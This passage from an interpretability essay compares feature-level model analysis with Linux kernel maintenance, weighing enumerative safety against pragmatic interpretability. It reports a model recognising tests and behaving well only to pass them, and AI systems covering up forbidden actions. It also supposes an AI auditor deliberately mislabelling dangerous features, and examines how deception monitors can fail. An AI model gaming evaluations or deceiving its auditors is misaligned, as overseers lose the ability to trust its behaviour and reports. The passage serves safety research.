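But random text makes the first test fairly easy. One neuron in the study responds mainly to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would pass almost every comparison with random text. It might also be good enough for someone investigating why a model gives wrong answers about Denver, but for enumerative safety, the rare response to tornadoes could be the one that matters.

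The unexplained remainder is a problem for the same reason. If analysts could not explain 2% to 4% of ten million units, the list would have 200,000 to 400,000 gaps. A maintainer can leave an obscure driver alone until somebody reports a bug, but an analyst trying to rule out dangerous behaviour cannot assume the gaps are harmless.

Lists of features that researchers extract with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, have had larger gaps. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activity at one point in a model with the autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He added that a list could miss half of the features and still raise the average prediction error only slightly.

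Bushnaq's estimate is more than two years old, but his warning about averages also applies to newer work. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity, which raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. Most of that activity therefore seems to matter little for ordinary text, but some of it could matter in situations too rare to affect the average.

### Trust through use and claims about the whole

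People trust Linux because they use it every day and developers repair what goes wrong. Users can accept releases with known regressions because they usually notice faults, which someone can then fix.

Olah wants to support a different sort of claim, such as that a model will never lie. Machine-learning researchers normally measure average performance, but this claim covers the worst case, including situations unlike any in training. Ordinary use reveals little about a model that behaves well until some rare condition arises. The XZ Utils backdoor was similarly hard to detect in ordinary use, and was discovered only because it slightly delayed logins.

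Analysts could not establish the claim by approving features one at a time either. A feature that represents whether anyone is monitoring the model is harmless by itself, and so is one for deleting files. A circuit that connects them might not be. Like the deadlock between a file system and the kernel's memory management, the danger would lie between two analysts' areas. Ten million features form a very large number of pairs:

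10⁷ × (10⁷ − 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹³

At one second per pair, checking them all would take about seven million person-years, and a dangerous circuit could involve more than two features.

Defenders of the approach can reply that most of these pairs are unrelated, as are most pairs of files in the kernel. If each feature had meaningful connections with 100 others, there would be 500 million pairs to check, which would take about 70 person-years at one second each. This reply holds only if researchers can tell meaningful connections from accidental ones, which interference weights make difficult.

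An attribution graph avoids the problem by explaining one case at a time, but it often fails to explain even that case. Anthropic's March 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and even those graphs showed only a small part of what the model was doing. Such a graph can still help with repairs, just as a kernel developer can trace a crash to its cause without explaining the rest of the kernel, but it cannot show that the model would respond safely to a different prompt.

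Partial understanding has helped to expose hidden behaviour at least once. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. Researchers found a pattern of activity associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted it while the model was running, the rate rose to about 8%. The subtraction only partly solved the problem, so the true rate may have been higher.

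The team could do this without listing all of Sonnet's features. But a surprisingly good test result had given them a reason to be suspicious, and they knew what to look for. Elhage and colleagues hope that a complete list would also reveal dangers nobody suspects.

### When a new model replaces the old one

A kernel maintainer's knowledge stays mostly correct from one release to the next. Even the busy merge window of autumn 2026 added only a little over 1% to the kernel's source. A company that trains a new model from scratch, however, replaces every weight. If a thousand analysts spent ten months labelling one model, the company could release its successor before they finished.

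If different networks learn the same features, which Olah calls universality, researchers would not have to start over with each new model. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, he compares networks to animals with similar anatomies and says that the same features, and even the same circuits, form in networks with different designs and training data. He writes in *Interpretability Dreams* that without universality, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

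Much of Cammarata's evidence comes from image models. His experiments suggest that neuron labels may carry over only partly from one model to another. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and could broadly understand all of them. But a small version might have one neuron for cars where a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. A label taken from the smaller network would be correct for the larger one, but not specific enough.

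A new model can also have abilities that its predecessor lacked. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Labels from an older model would be least useful for abilities that the older model barely had.

A company could measure how much of its knowledge carries over from one model to the next by applying last year's feature labels to this year's model and testing how well they predict its activity. It would have to report results separately for features related to deception and other dangers, because features for grammar or famous people probably carry over well and are so numerous that they could hide poor results elsewhere.

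Analysts would also keep their skills, as a kernel developer does when moving to another driver. If the analysts' methods became fast enough, outdated labels would matter less.

### Analysts that can be copied

AI could provide that speed. A hundred thousand copies of an AI analyst, each taking ten minutes per feature, would label ten million features in about 17 hours. Their knowledge would not be lost through resignations, so a truck factor based on departures would no longer apply. The project would still depend on continued access to the model, as the kernel's developers once depended on BitKeeper.

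Copies of a model also share its faults, so if one copy misreads a certain kind of feature, the others probably will too, however many check the work. Kernel developers reduce this risk by running several different models on each patch, but different models may have similar weaknesses if they were trained on similar data.

Olah's more serious worry is whether people should trust an AI to audit the safety of other AI systems. He expects that workarounds would tend to make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. He also compares AI-made explanations to the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which people cannot follow. Analysts who approved such explanations could end up like developers who commit AI-written code without understanding it.

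People can check some of an AI's work without trusting it. A good description of a neuron should predict what activates the neuron and what happens when someone switches it off. Tigges and colleagues ran tests like this, but they used another model to judge whether the descriptions predicted the activity.

Checking a sample catches carelessness much better than it catches deliberate deception. Suppose an AI analyst mislabelled 100 dangerous features out of ten million and described the rest correctly. Rechecking 10,000 features at random would take one person about ten months. The average accuracy would look almost perfect, and the checker would have only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the false labels.

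*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a faster way to get explanations. One copy of a model translates a record of the model's internal activity into ordinary text. A second copy tries to reconstruct the activity from that text, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

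That confirmation matters because the training does not directly reward truthful or readable explanations. The two copies could in principle come to use words in ways that people would misunderstand. Each translator also starts as a copy of the model it explains, so it may share some of its faults, and each new model needs a new translator.

Olah's compromise is to let AI speed up the work while people verify the important parts. Torvalds similarly looks more closely at some pull requests than at others, but he chooses them based on decades of experience with the kernel and its maintainers. People checking an AI's account of a new model would have much less basis for deciding what to check.

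### From complete understanding to repair

Many interpretability researchers now aim for less than a complete account of a model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda and Lindsey co-wrote, concluded that the field's methods needed conceptual and practical improvements. By December of that year, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse engineering for what it calls pragmatic interpretability. The team chooses problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and judges its progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named the audit of Sonnet 4.5 as one of the cases that influenced him.

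A year later Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic. His team had long aimed to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact, but a complete account proved difficult. It now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey says this is urgent because models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only their output may miss problems. He also says researchers need to find out why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

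Anthropic already runs monitors that use text translations of a model's internal activity, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Kernel maintainers handle regressions in a similar way to tracing an incident to its cause and watching for a recurrence. The experience of Linux supports this programme better than it supports enumerative safety, because a team can repair a fault it has found without understanding everything else. But maintainers usually get another chance after a mistake, and a sufficiently capable model might do serious harm the first time.

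Olah's case for working upwards from small parts also points to a risk in the pragmatists' approach. A researcher who looks for a dog-head detector in an image model can seem to find one in a layer that contains only separate features for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head very well. A deception monitor could fail in the same way, by responding to things that usually accompany deception and missing a case where they are absent. Pragmatists can test a monitor on known examples of deception, but those examples may differ from the ones that matter most.

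Researchers could test the argument from Linux directly by planting hidden behaviour in models and asking teams to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a benchmark of this kind, in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the translations did better than those using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

To test divided understanding, researchers would plant some behaviours in models that depend on a single group of features and others that depend on a combination of groups. One team would divide the features among its members, while another, with the same total time, would let everyone investigate the whole model. Some models would contain no planted behaviours, so the researchers could count false alarms. If the divided team found most of the single-group behaviours but missed most of the combined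 ones, it would need people who studied how the parts interact, as the kernel project does. If it found both kinds about equally often, researchers would have much stronger reason to think that a large team could understand a model that no single member understood.
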